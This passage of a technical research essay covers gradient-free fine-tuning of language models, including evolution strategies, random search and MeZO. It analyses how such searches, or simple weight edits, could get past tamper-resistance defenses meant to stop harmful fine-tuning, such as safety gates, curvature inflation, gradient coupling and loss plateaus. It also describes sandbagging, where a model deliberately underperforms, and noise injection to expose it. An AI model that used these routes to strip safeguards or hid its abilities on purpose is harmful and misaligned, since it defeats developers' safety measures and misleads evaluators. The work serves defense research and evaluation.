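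An evolution strategy (ES) doesn't have to approximate the local slope, so its perturbation scale σ can be larger than the radius of a finite difference. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For 8 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000011. Qiu and colleagues used a σ of 0.001, roughly 90 times as large. At such radii the update can also reflect third and higher derivatives, and for some smooth functions it grows without limit as d increases. The theorem holds in the limit of large d, so it doesn't give an exact cut-off for a particular model. MeZO's usual radius on language models is also about 0.001, so the two methods often use perturbations of similar size.

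MeZO and ES also usually have different objectives. MeZO normally lowers the loss on each token of a reference answer, whereas ES typically raises a score for complete answers that the model writes itself. This score can be simply right or wrong. If two perturbed models both fail a question, their scores don't show which is better. This helps explain why MeZO can learn from one pair of loss values, while ES with right-or-wrong rewards has often seemed to need about 30 models. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a threshold population size below which almost no pair of models gives a usable signal and training stalls. The threshold depends on how finely graded the reward is.

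Z-scores make the update independent of the reward's scale. Multiplying every reward in the example by 1,000 would leave the z-scores and the step unchanged, whereas an ordinary gradient step would become 1,000 times as long. But z-scores also give meaningless differences as much weight as real ones. With a population of two, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.9 or by 0.0001. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* attributes the failure of small populations more to this normalization than to population size itself.

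### Adapting the shape of the noise

The large-scale methods add noise of the same size to every weight. CMA-ES, a popular evolution strategy for smaller problems, draws its noise from a Gaussian distribution and learns the full covariance matrix, which sets how much each weight varies and which weights vary together. The search can then take long steps in directions where the loss changes slowly and short ones where it changes quickly.

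This matrix has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. For 1,600 weights that is about 1.3 million, which is easy to store. For 8 billion weights it is 3.2 × 10¹⁹, which would fill 64 million terabytes at two bytes per entry, and the search would also need enough scores to estimate them all. The language-model applications that Qiu and colleagues list are correspondingly small. One tuned the 325 weights of a model's last layer, and another tuned up to 1,600 adapter weights.

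### Results against reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the high-scoring answers more likely. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The task, Countdown, asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 for 950. They used the same settings for every ES run, including 30 perturbed models per generation, but tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model. The total number of answers scored was the same for every method. The table shows accuracy in percent.

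| Model | Before training | Best of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The small population was surprising because earlier work had used far larger populations on much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues put the size of those populations at 10,000 or more, but Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440 for the best known of those studies.

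Later comparisons found a smaller advantage or none. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reused the same ES code on two models and four mathematical tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The studies disagree mostly on how well GRPO performs. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO reached 14.8% in the original study, 27.5% in *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), and 56.4% in the tests by Abdi and colleagues. ES reached 37.3%, 44.2% and 53.0% in the same three studies, respectively. The original finding that ES is clearly better may therefore be largely due to weak reinforcement learning baselines, but the later results still support the finding that ES works.

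Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also found that ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B separately on arithmetic, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 generations, ES was ahead of GRPO on three tasks but behind by 6.8 percentage points on chemistry. After 300, it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

These results do not show that ES would match the fine-tuning attacks that most weight defenses face. In reinforcement learning, the gradient method, like ES, receives little information, usually one score for a whole answer. Harmful fine-tuning normally trains on written examples, which provide a target for every token, and backpropagation uses all of those targets.

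### Progress when every perturbed model is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the name "evolution strategy" is mostly misleading for language models, because it suggests that the method finds better models among the offspring and moves toward them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring 30 perturbed models on the same 800 problems in each generation. At first, many perturbed models beat the current one. Partway through training none did, yet the current model kept improving.

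When random noise is added to billions of weights, the noise vectors all have almost exactly the same length, so moving that distance does similar damage to every perturbed model. Subtracting the mean reward removes this shared damage and leaves the differences between directions. Dailey and colleagues checked that these differences are informative by testing the same 300 directions at several radii. Directions that did relatively well at a large radius also tended to do relatively well at a small one.

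A smaller σ produced more perturbed models that beat the current one, but training progressed much more slowly. At σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, the real differences between models were too small to detect through the noise in their scores. At σ = 0.001, nearly every perturbed model was worse, but the scores were a more reliable guide to which directions were good or bad.

Dailey and colleagues also calculate how much of each update is useful. If the reward is linear in the weights, the update moves an average distance of α along the gradient, regardless of the gradient's size. It also moves about α√((d − 1)/N) in directions that don't affect the reward. With 7 billion weights (d) and 30 perturbed models (N), that is about 15,000 times as far as it moves along the gradient.

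*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from a similar calculation that applying ES directly to all of a language model's weights is ineffective and unstable, and that the search should be confined to a much smaller, task-specific space. The premise is sound, but most irrelevant movement does no harm if the effective rank is low, and the Countdown results show that direct ES can be effective. The concern about stability has more support. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, a model with 500 million weights trained on grade-school mathematics got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16, but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights were less sensitive to population size, with much closer results at 16, 32 and 64.

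### Distance travelled and forgetting

Irrelevant movement accumulates over a training run like a random walk. Hoy and colleagues derive a formula for the total distance after T generations:

distance² ≈ α²dT/N

The experiment used a learning rate of 0.00075 and 30 perturbed models on a model with 4 billion weights. The formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 generations and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO, trained on the same four tasks in sequence, had moved only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the last. Most of the distance ES moves is therefore noise, which amounts to only about 0.001 per weight after the first task.

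Although the two methods moved in nearly perpendicular directions, they ended up in the same region of low loss. Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions, and none of the mixtures did much worse than the originals. But the extra movement had side effects. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

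Abdi and colleagues saw more forgetting with ES on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Performance on Countdown, the training task, had almost stopped improving by about generation 200, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, continued to fall and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

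Qiu and colleagues had reported the opposite. When they trained a model to give short answers, ES changed its behaviour on other prompts less than GRPO did for a similar reward. Models trained with GRPO also sometimes earned a high reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, which models trained with ES never did. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because ES optimises the average reward over a neighbourhood of models, and the neighbours of a model that exploits the reward seldom exploit it too. The experiment covered one task with two training prompts, so it is weaker evidence about forgetting over long runs.

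Forgetting matters to a weight holder who wants the final model to be capable. The random-walk formula suggests two ways to reduce it. Stopping early shortens the walk, and quadrupling the population halves the distance over the same number of generations but takes four times as much computation.

### Larger populations with low-rank noise

Ordinary ES makes poor use of a GPU. Each perturbed model needs its own version of every weight matrix, so the hardware spends most of its time moving weights in and out of memory. Sarkar and colleagues reduce this cost with EGGROLL, which, like LOZO, builds the noise for each matrix from two thin random matrices, here called A and B:

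E = ABᵀ/√r

The rank r is the number of columns in A and B, and it can be as low as 1. For an input u, the perturbed layer computes

(M + σE)u = Mu + (σ/√r)A(Bᵀu)

The population shares the matrix M, and each perturbed model adds only a small correction. With large populations, training ran more than a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES, at up to 91% of the speed of inference alone. The final update isn't limited to rank one, because it sums the noise of many models, which points in different directions.

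Rank-one noise covers a tiny part of the space of possible weight changes, but it loses little accuracy when the reward is close to linear over the distance probed. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in this case it raises the variance of the update by only 0.098% compared with ordinary Gaussian noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. When the reward curves in more complicated ways, low-rank noise can move the search in the wrong direction, and they construct a function for which the average update moves away from a maximum.

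Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL mainly on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models that leave more memory free for large populations than Transformers do. With the same hardware and training time, a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter version improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Kaya and Hashemi then dropped the mirrored pairs and compared each model with the average of the others, which halves the number of evaluations per direction. In equal time, their method scored 14.1 percentage points higher than EGGROLL on grade-school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 7.9 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model.

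EGGROLL can also train a language model from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time and stores its weights as 8-bit integers. With 1,048,576 perturbed models per update, the network reached a lower loss than a small Transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58), but training took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. With only two perturbed models per update, which is comparable to MeZO, the network did much worse on the same data.

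### Keeping the best perturbation

Random search is simpler than ES. It scores random changes and keeps the best, without combining them to estimate a direction. On geometric grounds, this should fail on a large model, because a random direction in d dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 1/√d with any fixed direction. For 8 billion weights, that is 0.000011. The chance that the cosine exceeds some larger value c is roughly e^(−dc²/2), which for c = 0.01 is less than 10^(−170,000).

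Drawing more samples improves the best one very slowly. If the reward is linear, the best of 5,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.00004 with the gradient. The weighted sum that ES would compute from the same 5,000 scores has a cosine of about 0.0008, nearly 20 times as high. Even a direction that scores poorly is useful to ES, because the opposite direction is probably good.

Dailey and colleagues compared the weighted sum with using only the best perturbation. In each generation, they took the best of the 30 noise vectors, shrank it to the length of a normal ES update and added it to the weights. The model still improved, but much less than with the weighted sum. Shrinking the change was essential because, at full size, even the best perturbed model was usually worse than the current one. A search that keeps a change only if the score improves, as Square Attack does with images,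 would have stalled at full size.

### How common useful variants are

Despite this geometry, Gan and Isola found that random changes often improve large language models. They define solution density as the probability that Gaussian noise of a given size raises a model's score by at least some margin. They added noise with a σ of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models and tested 500 perturbed versions of each model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the share of perturbed models that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. Noise that helped on one task often hurt on another.

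It is surprising that random noise can improve the model, given how far GRPO had to move it. GRPO moved Qwen3-4B's weights a distance of 1.0 to learn Countdown. Noise with a σ of 0.005 would move them more than 300 in total, but typically only 0.005 along GRPO's direction, or 0.5% of the way. If there were only one good direction, such noise would be useless. Either many different directions help, or the score depends partly on something that is easy to change.

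Gan and Isola built RandOpt on this finding. It scores up to 5,000 perturbed models on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among them. On Countdown, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.8% to 63.6%, compared with 60.3% for ES and 10.0% for GRPO with similar compute. Much of the gain comes from voting. A single perturbed model substantially beat the original on several tasks but did much worse than the group of 50.

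Some of RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K is only in formatting. Gan and Isola separated the questions Qwen2.5-3B had got wrong from those it had solved but formatted in a way the grader rejected. RandOpt corrected wrong answers on 12.3% of the test questions and fixed the formatting on another 19.0%.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt that they come from expert models near the pretrained weights. Perturbing a single component in the first layer of OLMo-3-7B recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown. With the weights unchanged, they then gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. This raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. On Countdown, ordinary random sampling from the unchanged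 model, followed by a vote, did as well as either method. They attribute the gains to selection and voting over the more varied answers that noise produces.

They also report results for a "model soup", a single model made by averaging the weights of several. This is closer to what a weight holder would want, since it can write free text without a vote. It scored 68.4% on Countdown, compared with 66.6% for the original model and about 91% for the voting methods, and it was slightly worse than the original on MATH-500. Gan and Isola had more success turning the group into one model by training a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the group's answers. This raised its GSM8K score from 58.8% to 74.9%, but the training used ordinary gradient descent.

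High scores in a random search can also be due to luck, as *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) notes. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the top scorer among thousands of candidates tends to score above its true accuracy. Testing the top candidates on new questions corrects for this.

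### Noise that uncovers hidden abilities

Random noise can also help detect sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested models whose prompts told them to underperform, and "password-locked" models, which had learned to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights (σ between 0 and 0.01) raised the scores of both kinds. For the models told to underperform, trying five noise patterns at each level consistently produced an improvement, and a single pattern was enough in 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. Noise never helped when the prompt contained the password and the model was already doing its best.

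A plausible explanation is that underperforming requires a mechanism on top of the ability itself. The model has to work out a good answer, or at least be able to, and then avoid giving it. If that mechanism is more fragile than the ability, some level of noise will disrupt the mechanism and mostly spare the ability. The search doesn't need a precise direction, because many different changes can break the mechanism.

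Later tests were less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports adding low-rank noise to sandbagging models after an exercise in which one team tried to detect another team's models. The noise sometimes raised performance, by up to 25% on two benchmarks for one model, but the method was unreliable and could not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary cases in which a model does badly because nobody has found the right way to prompt it. This fits the finding that many large models improve with noise. Gan and Isola argue that sandbagging does not explain their own results, since RandOpt also raised the Countdown score of the OLMo-3-7B base model, whose training data and methods are public, from 9.8% to 30.2%.

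### Why the ability must already be present

Random perturbations contain no information about the task, and selecting among them supplies very little. Choosing one of 5,000 perturbed models conveys at most log₂ 5,000, or about 12 bits, and choosing the best 50 conveys at most about 400 bits. That may be enough to pick out a model that uses the right format or no longer avoids correct answers, but it is far too little to specify a body of facts that the original model lacks.

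Gan and Isola found that RandOpt achieved almost nothing on models without pretraining, did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, and started to produce large gains on Countdown at about 1.5 billion. They also tested a small network that continues curves. After pretraining on a mixture of straight lines, waves and other shapes, some randomly perturbed versions continued a given straight line well, but none did without pretraining.

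ES has a looser limit because it uses many scores over many generations. A run with 30 models and 500 generations produces 15,000 scores. EGGROLL's character-level network shows that enough scores can build an ability from scratch, but training it took about a million perturbed models per update, even though the network was small. The successful runs with 30 models all started from a pretrained model, usually one that could already do at least part of the task.

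It is still unclear how far a search can go beyond a model's existing abilities. Gan and Isola found that the benefit of larger populations levelled off in their experiments. They suggest that further progress may require moving well away from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by guessing.

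## What a search that sees only the loss can find at each defense

A zeroth-order optimizer chooses its steps using only the loss values it measures. If two models have the same loss at every setting of their trainable weights, the optimizer will take the same steps on both, given the same seeds and data, even if one returns false gradients. Giving the same outputs at release is not enough, because each probe changes the weights slightly before measuring the loss.

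The constructions and measurements below come from the named papers. The toy calculations and the resulting predictions for real models are inferences from those constructions, and the papers do not report them.

### Backward blocking

Suppose a model has one weight, x, and outputs x. A gate passes the output through unchanged but sets the gradient to zero in the backward pass. The loss is ½(x − 3)². Gradient descent from x = 0, where the loss is 4.5, never moves. A finite difference uses the losses at x = 0.01 and x = −0.01, which are 4.47005 and 4.53005, and gives the correct slope of −3. With finite-difference slopes and a learning rate of 0.5, the first three steps reach 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and the loss falls to 0.07.

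The same reasoning applies to the Unidirectional Safety Gate, whose cubic layer and inverse adapter cancel for any hidden state the adapter can recover, including states the model never produced before release. When a search changes the Transformer layers, the gate passes the new hidden states forward just as accurately. The search therefore measures the same harmful loss as it would on the unprotected model and should progress at the same rate.

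Rounding errors could make the two runs differ. Huang and colleagues passed hidden states from 500 benign examples through the adapter in six versions of the protected model. The most likely next token never changed, and the recovered states differed from the originals by less than 0.3%. Hidden states from harmful examples are harder to recover accurately. The adapter needs the squared length of the part of each state that the matrix W retains, and the provider chose W to make that part close to zero for harmful text, so rounding errors make up a larger share of it. If these errors shifted the harmful loss erratically by 0.0001 between probes, a finite difference with a radius of 0.001 would be off by about 0.05. That is small compared with slopes near 1, and the errors would tend to average out over many steps.

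A measurement from the MeZO paper that uses only forward passes could show where the gradient stops. Malladi and colleagues perturb one layer at a time and estimate the length of that layer's gradient from the size of the resulting slope in the loss, which takes two forward passes per layer. On a gated model given a harmful example, backpropagation would give a zero gradient for every Transformer layer, while the forward estimates would be nonzero. A single random direction can give a small slope by chance, so the test should average over several directions.

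Huang and colleagues exclude attacks that tamper with the gate, but a gradient-free search runs the gate unmodified and does not use the backward pass. A successful search would not contradict their results, which cover only supervised fine-tuning with AdamW. It would show that encrypting the gate or merging it with nearby computations is not enough, because the model must still give users correct outputs, and the search requires nothing else.

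A weight holder who can edit the software can replace the gate's backward pass with one that leaves the gradient unchanged. Because the gate already leaves the forward signal unchanged, this would restore the exact slope for every weight. Backpropagation needs far less computation than gradient-free search, so gradient-free search is most relevant when the provider has made the gate impossible to open.

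### Curvature inflation

SpecDef also leaves the model's outputs unchanged at release, but it changes how they respond when the weights move. A toy model with three weights shows the effect:

L = ½(ab − 2)² + ½(c − 1)²

The weights a and b stand for a rescaled layer and the layer that compensates for it, and c stands for all the ordinary weights. The undefended and defended versions both start with ab = 1 and c = 0, but the undefended version has a = b = 1, while the defended version has a = α = 10,000 and b = 1/α = 0.0001.

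The curvature along b is a². In the undefended version, the largest curvature is about 4 near the solution, so a learning rate of 0.25 is safe and the error in c falls tenfold in about eight steps. In the defended version, the curvature along b is 100 million, which limits the learning rate to 2/α², or 0.00000002. At half that limit, one step moves b to 0.0002 and makes the product exactly right. But the same step moves c by only 0.00000001, and reducing the error in c tenfold would take about 230 million steps. At five times the limit, the error in the product grows ninefold with each step.

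The toy model also explains why a moderate multiplier can help an attacker. Each step multiplies the error in ab by about 1 − ηα². With η = 0.000001, a multiplier of 1,000 makes this factor zero, so one step removes an error that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of steps to remove. A multiplier of 10,000 makes the factor −99, and training diverges. Rosati and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA. At the lowest learning rate, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the number of steps from 580 to 16, although at least one run diverged. Every run diverged with a multiplier of 10,000.

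#### Steps without gradients

Replacing the gradient with a finite difference does not raise the limit on the learning rate. If the random direction has a component z along b, a zeroth-order step multiplies the error in ab by about 1 − ηα²z². The average square of this factor is

1 − 2ηα² + 3η²α⁴

This is below 1 only if η is less than 2/(3α²), which is a third of the limit for gradient descent. The factor of 3 comes from the randomness of z.

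The theory behind MeZO leads to the same answer. SGD itself now needs hundreds of millions of steps, and by the formula from the MeZO paper, a zeroth-order method should need about three times as many. That ratio is misleadingly encouraging on its own. It is small because a single direction has almost all the curvature, which makes the effective rank of this loss close to 1.

An evolution strategy that normalizes its scores has the same problem, because normalization fixes the length of the step but not its effect on the output. In the runs by Hoy and colleagues, each generation moved a typical weight by about 0.00014. In the toy model, moving b by that amount changes the output by 1.4, which is more than the original output. A smaller learning rate would avoid this but also slow down every other weight.

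Giving less weight to steep directions does not help much either. The 1.5-SPSA method measures the curvature along each random direction and discounts the steep ones, but almost every random direction has some component along b. In the toy model, nearly all of them would therefore look steep, and the method would discount them by similar amounts. CMA-ES could in principle take small steps along b and long ones elsewhere, but it is impractical for a language model.

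#### The usual radius is too large

At a radius of 0.001, which MeZO typically uses, moving b up or down changes the output by 10. The loss from the product term rises from 0.5 to 40.5 in one direction and 60.5 in the other. The difference between these two losses still gives the correct slope, −10,000, because this loss is exactly quadratic. A language model's loss is not quadratic over such distances, so the difference between the losses of two badly disrupted models may not give the slope at the original weights.

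In a real weight matrix the disruption is larger, because the noise affects every output. Suppose a signal of size p passes through one inflated direction. The rescaled matrix enlarges it to αp, and the compensating layer shrinks it back. Adding independent noise of size ε to every weight in the compensating layer adds an error of about εαp to each of its outputs. With 4,096 outputs, α = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the total error is about 640 times the signal.

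To keep this error below 1% of the signal, the radius would have to be about 0.000000016. At that radius, the loss hardly changes when the ordinary weights move. If the loss is a little above 2 and stored as a 32-bit float, the smallest possible change is 0.00000024, so slopes below about 8 would usually be measured as zero. A single radius for all the weights is therefore either too large for the rescaled layers or too small for the others.

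#### A very slow way out

A search with a finite radius does have one effect that gradient descent lacks. On average, it descends the smoothed loss, which takes in the surroundings of the current weights. Malladi and colleagues suggest that this may favour flatter regions. For the toy model the effect is easy to calculate. Let the target for the product be y, and add independent Gaussian noise σu to a and σv to b. The error becomes

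(ab − y) + σ(av + bu) + σ²uv

The three parts are uncorrelated, so the average of the squared error is the sum of their average squares. The smoothed loss is therefore

½[(ab − y)² + σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴]

The middle term penalizes large weights. For a fixed product, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal, which is also where the curvature is lowest. The search slowly undoes the rescaling by following the smoothed loss.

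In the best case for the search, it averages enough directions to follow the smoothed loss exactly and always uses the learning rate 1/a², which rises as a falls. Each step then lowers a by about σ²/a, and so lowers a² by about 2σ². Reducing a² from α² to about 1 takes roughly α²/(2σ²) steps, which is 50 trillion when α = 10,000 and σ = 0.001. Making the radius σ ten times as large would reduce this to 500 billion steps but disrupt the model ten times as much.

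Smoothing could also help by lowering the curvature, at least if the loss has a ceiling. If the loss always lies between 0 and R, the curvature of its smoothed version is at most about 0.48R/σ² in any direction. With R = 10 and σ = 0.001, this limit is 4.8 million, about 20 times below the toy model's curvature of 100 million. With a multiplier of a million, the toy model's curvature is a trillion, about 200,000 times the limit. A language model's loss has no strict ceiling, but it levels off to some extent once the output is nonsense.

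Smoothing the loss probably does not make the search work against curvature inflation. The smoothed loss has low curvature because most of the models in the average are already broken, and improving the ordinary weights does little for a model whose rescaled layers produce noise. The signal about harmful ability would therefore shrink along with the curvature. The lower curvature is still the best argument that avoiding gradients might help against this defense, and it deserves a test.

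#### What does help

The loss is steep in a and b. If the optimizer holds both fixed and changes only c, the loss as a function of c is exactly the undefended one, with a curvature of 1. Holding the rescaled matrix and its compensating layer fixed also recovers the undefended loss in any network where the two still multiply to the original matrix. Gradient descent benefits as much as a zeroth-order method does and needs less computation.

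An attacker can also rebalance the weights directly. Replacing 10,000 and 0.0001 with 1 and 1 leaves the output unchanged and removes the curvature in one operation, whereas a search on the smoothed loss would take trillions of steps. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone could combine the compensated layers, and they do not claim security against a determined attacker. They also tried cruder remedies, storing the weights at lower precision and scaling them down, but these immediately made the model numerically unstable. Success depends on knowing how the defense changed the weights, and choosing a first-order or zeroth-order method does not provide that knowledge.

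### Coupling

In a model trained with SEAM, the gradients of the harmful and benign losses, g_a and g_b, point in opposing directions. Both gradients are accurate, so a zeroth-order method has no false gradient to avoid. Its estimate of g_a is noisy but correct on average, so to first order its steps raise the benign loss as much as gradient descent does for the same reduction in the harmful loss.

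The noise in zeroth-order steps further raises the benign loss, by about ½η²‖g_a‖² tr(H_b) per step when each step uses one random direction. Here tr(H_b) is the sum of the benign loss's curvatures. If that sum is 1,000 and the learning rate is 0.0001, the extra rise is 0.05 for each unit of reduction in the harmful loss. Halving the learning rate halves this extra rise but doubles the number of steps.

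#### Directions that avoid the damage

The conflict between the losses comes from following the harmful gradient alone. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some changes to the weights lower both losses. A random search finds such changes often. The slopes of the two losses along a random Gaussian direction have a correlation equal to the cosine between the gradients, which I will write as k. The probability that a small step along the direction lowers both losses is

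¼ + arcsin(k)/(2π)

This fraction is one in six for a cosine of −0.5, about 7% for −0.9, and zero for −1. A search that measures both losses at each probe could therefore tell harmful progress that damages the model from harmful progress that does not, though it would need twice as many forward passes.

Backpropagation can find these directions more efficiently. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, adding the benign loss to the objective with a weight of 0.5 gives the gradient g_a + 0.5g_b. A small descent step using this gradient leaves the benign loss unchanged and lowers the harmful loss at 75% of the original rate. Wang and colleagues tested weights only up to 0.2. This toy calculation does not determine what weight would defeat their defense, since that depends on the real gradients and how they change during training. It suggests that, for coupling, the choice of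 objective matters more than whether the method is first-order or zeroth-order.

#### How far the trap extends

SEAM's objective controls the angle between the gradients only at the released weights. To estimate how that angle changes, its training procedure also computes gradients a distance of 0.001 away. This distance is a setting for the calculation, not a measure of how far from the released weights the gradients stay opposed.

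Two toy losses show why the extent matters. Let the harmful loss be −x and the benign loss be 0.01 sin(100x). At x = 0 their slopes are −1 and 1, so the gradients are opposed. But moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the harmful loss by 1 and never raises the benign loss by more than 0.01, because the opposition comes from a small ripple. A finite difference with a radius of 0.001 would still measure the opposition, because smoothing over that distance leaves 99.5% of the benign slope. With a radius of 0.03, only about 1% would remain. If the benign loss were x instead, its slope would be 1 at any radius, and moving x to 1 would raise it by 1.

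A defense trained only on the angle at one point could produce either kind of trap. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that SEAM's trap is more than a ripple, at least along the path of ordinary fine-tuning. One step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001 can change each of a model's seven billion weights by about that amount, a total distance of about 8. The model collapsed after 250 such steps, so the collapse came thousands of times farther away than the distance of 0.001 used in training. When Wang and colleagues removed the term that opposes the gradients, the same attacks left the model's general abilities largely intact.

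In a zeroth-order run with a radius of 0.001, each probe moves the model a long way in total but only about 0.001 along the harmful gradient. If the curvature were constant over that range, the smoothed gradients would be identical to the exact ones and the trap would be just as strong. They can differ only where the curvature changes. SEAM's objective does not rule out such changes, but its published tests do not show that they occur.

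Simply measuring the angle after a long gradient-free run could mislead an evaluator. If random drift has moved every weight by about s, the average product of the two gradients is approximately

g_a·g_b + s² tr(H_aH_b)

where H_a and H_b are the Hessians of the two losses. The last term is positive if the losses curve steeply in the same directions, which is likely for two text-prediction tasks. Suppose that they share ten directions with a curvature of 100, and that the product starts at −0.5. A drift of 0.001 raises it to −0.4, and a drift of 0.005 raises it to 2. But the gradients now agree mainly because the drift has damaged both abilities and both losses would fall if training repaired them. Once it did, the original conflict could return.

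A more informative comparison would plot benign loss against harmful loss during training for both plain SGD and the zeroth-order method. If both methods fall into the same trap, the zeroth-order curve should lie on or above the SGD curve. A curve clearly below it would mean that the wider probes had led the zeroth-order method along a path that SGD missed, with lower benign loss at the same harmful loss.

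### Plateaus

On a plateau, a finite difference subtracts two nearly equal losses, so arithmetic precision limits what it can detect. The table shows the smallest nonzero slope a finite difference can return with a radius of 0.001 when the loss is between 2 and 4.

| Number format of the loss | Gap between neighbouring values | Smallest nonzero slope |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.016 | 7.8 |
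| FP16 (16 bits) | 0.0020 | 0.98 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000024 | 0.00012 |
| 64-bit | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ |

These figures are the best case, since rounding inside the forward pass usually adds more error than rounding the final loss. Software often computes the loss in 32 bits even when it stores the weights in 16. The slope along a random Gaussian direction is typically about as large as the length of the gradient, so a 32-bit search gets little usable information from the loss once the gradient is shorter than about 0.0001. Computing everything in 64 bits would lower this limit but make each pass much slower.

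Backpropagation does not have this limit, because it never subtracts two losses. An attacker on a shallow plateau is therefore worse off without gradients. Suppose the loss is 2 + 0.00001 · ½(x − 3)², which has a slope of −0.00003 at x = 0. Backpropagation can return that slope accurately, and a learning rate of 50,000 then takes x through the same steps as in the backward-blocking example. A 32-bit finite difference with a radius of 0.001 would usually return zero, because the two losses differ by only 0.00000006.

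The same example shows why flatness alone may be a weak defense against first-order methods. Rosati and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to succeed because low curvature permits larger steps. Adam enlarges its steps automatically to some extent, because it divides each gradient by its recent size. Partly for this reason, BECON combines a plateau with a high condition number, so that a few steep directions keep the learning rate low while the slope in the others stays small.

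A finite difference can probably detect the slope on BECON's plateau. BECON penalizes the drop in harmful loss after a move of 0.1 along the harmful gradient. The gradient would be shorter than 0.00012 only if that drop were less than about 0.000012. Nguyen and colleagues found that longer training and higher learning rates eventually made the model harmful, so a usable slope remained somewhere along the path. A zeroth-order search should also be able to follow that slope, but more slowly.

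#### Reaching past the edge

A search with a wider radius can detect a drop in the loss beyond the plateau, but only if a probe moves far enough in the right direction. Suppose the plateau's only edge is a distance D away in one direction. A probe with radius ε typically moves only about ε toward or away from the edge, and moves three times that far in about one pair of probes in 370. The radius must therefore be at least about D/3 for the search to reach the edge regularly.

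The wider the probe, the more it damages the model. If the loss is roughly quadratic, random noise of size ε raises it by about

½ε² tr(H)

where tr(H) is now the sum of the curvatures of the model's loss on ordinary text. If this sum is 10,000, a purely illustrative figure, a radius of 0.001 raises the loss by 0.005 and a radius of 0.01 raises it by 0.5. Allowing a rise of at most 0.1 limits the radius to about 0.0045, so the search could find an edge up to about 0.013 away.

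An edge 0.1 away, the distance over which BECON measures flatness, would need a radius of about 0.033. At that radius, the loss is predicted to rise by more than 5, which would leave little of the model working. Two models this damaged may differ in loss for many reasons unrelated to the edge. The comparison with BECON is rough because its training measured the distance in LoRA's added weights and checked only one direction. Still, it shows that a plateau can be small next to the total length of a probe but wide compared with the distance the probe moves in any useful direction.

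Three things could improve the odds:

- **Many ways out.** If a million perpendicular directions all lead to an edge five radii away, a single random change has about a 25% chance of crossing at least one. With only one such direction, the chance is about one in 3.5 million. Gan and Isola's finding that random noise often improves large models suggests that useful directions can be common, but they did not test models that a defender had placed on a plateau.
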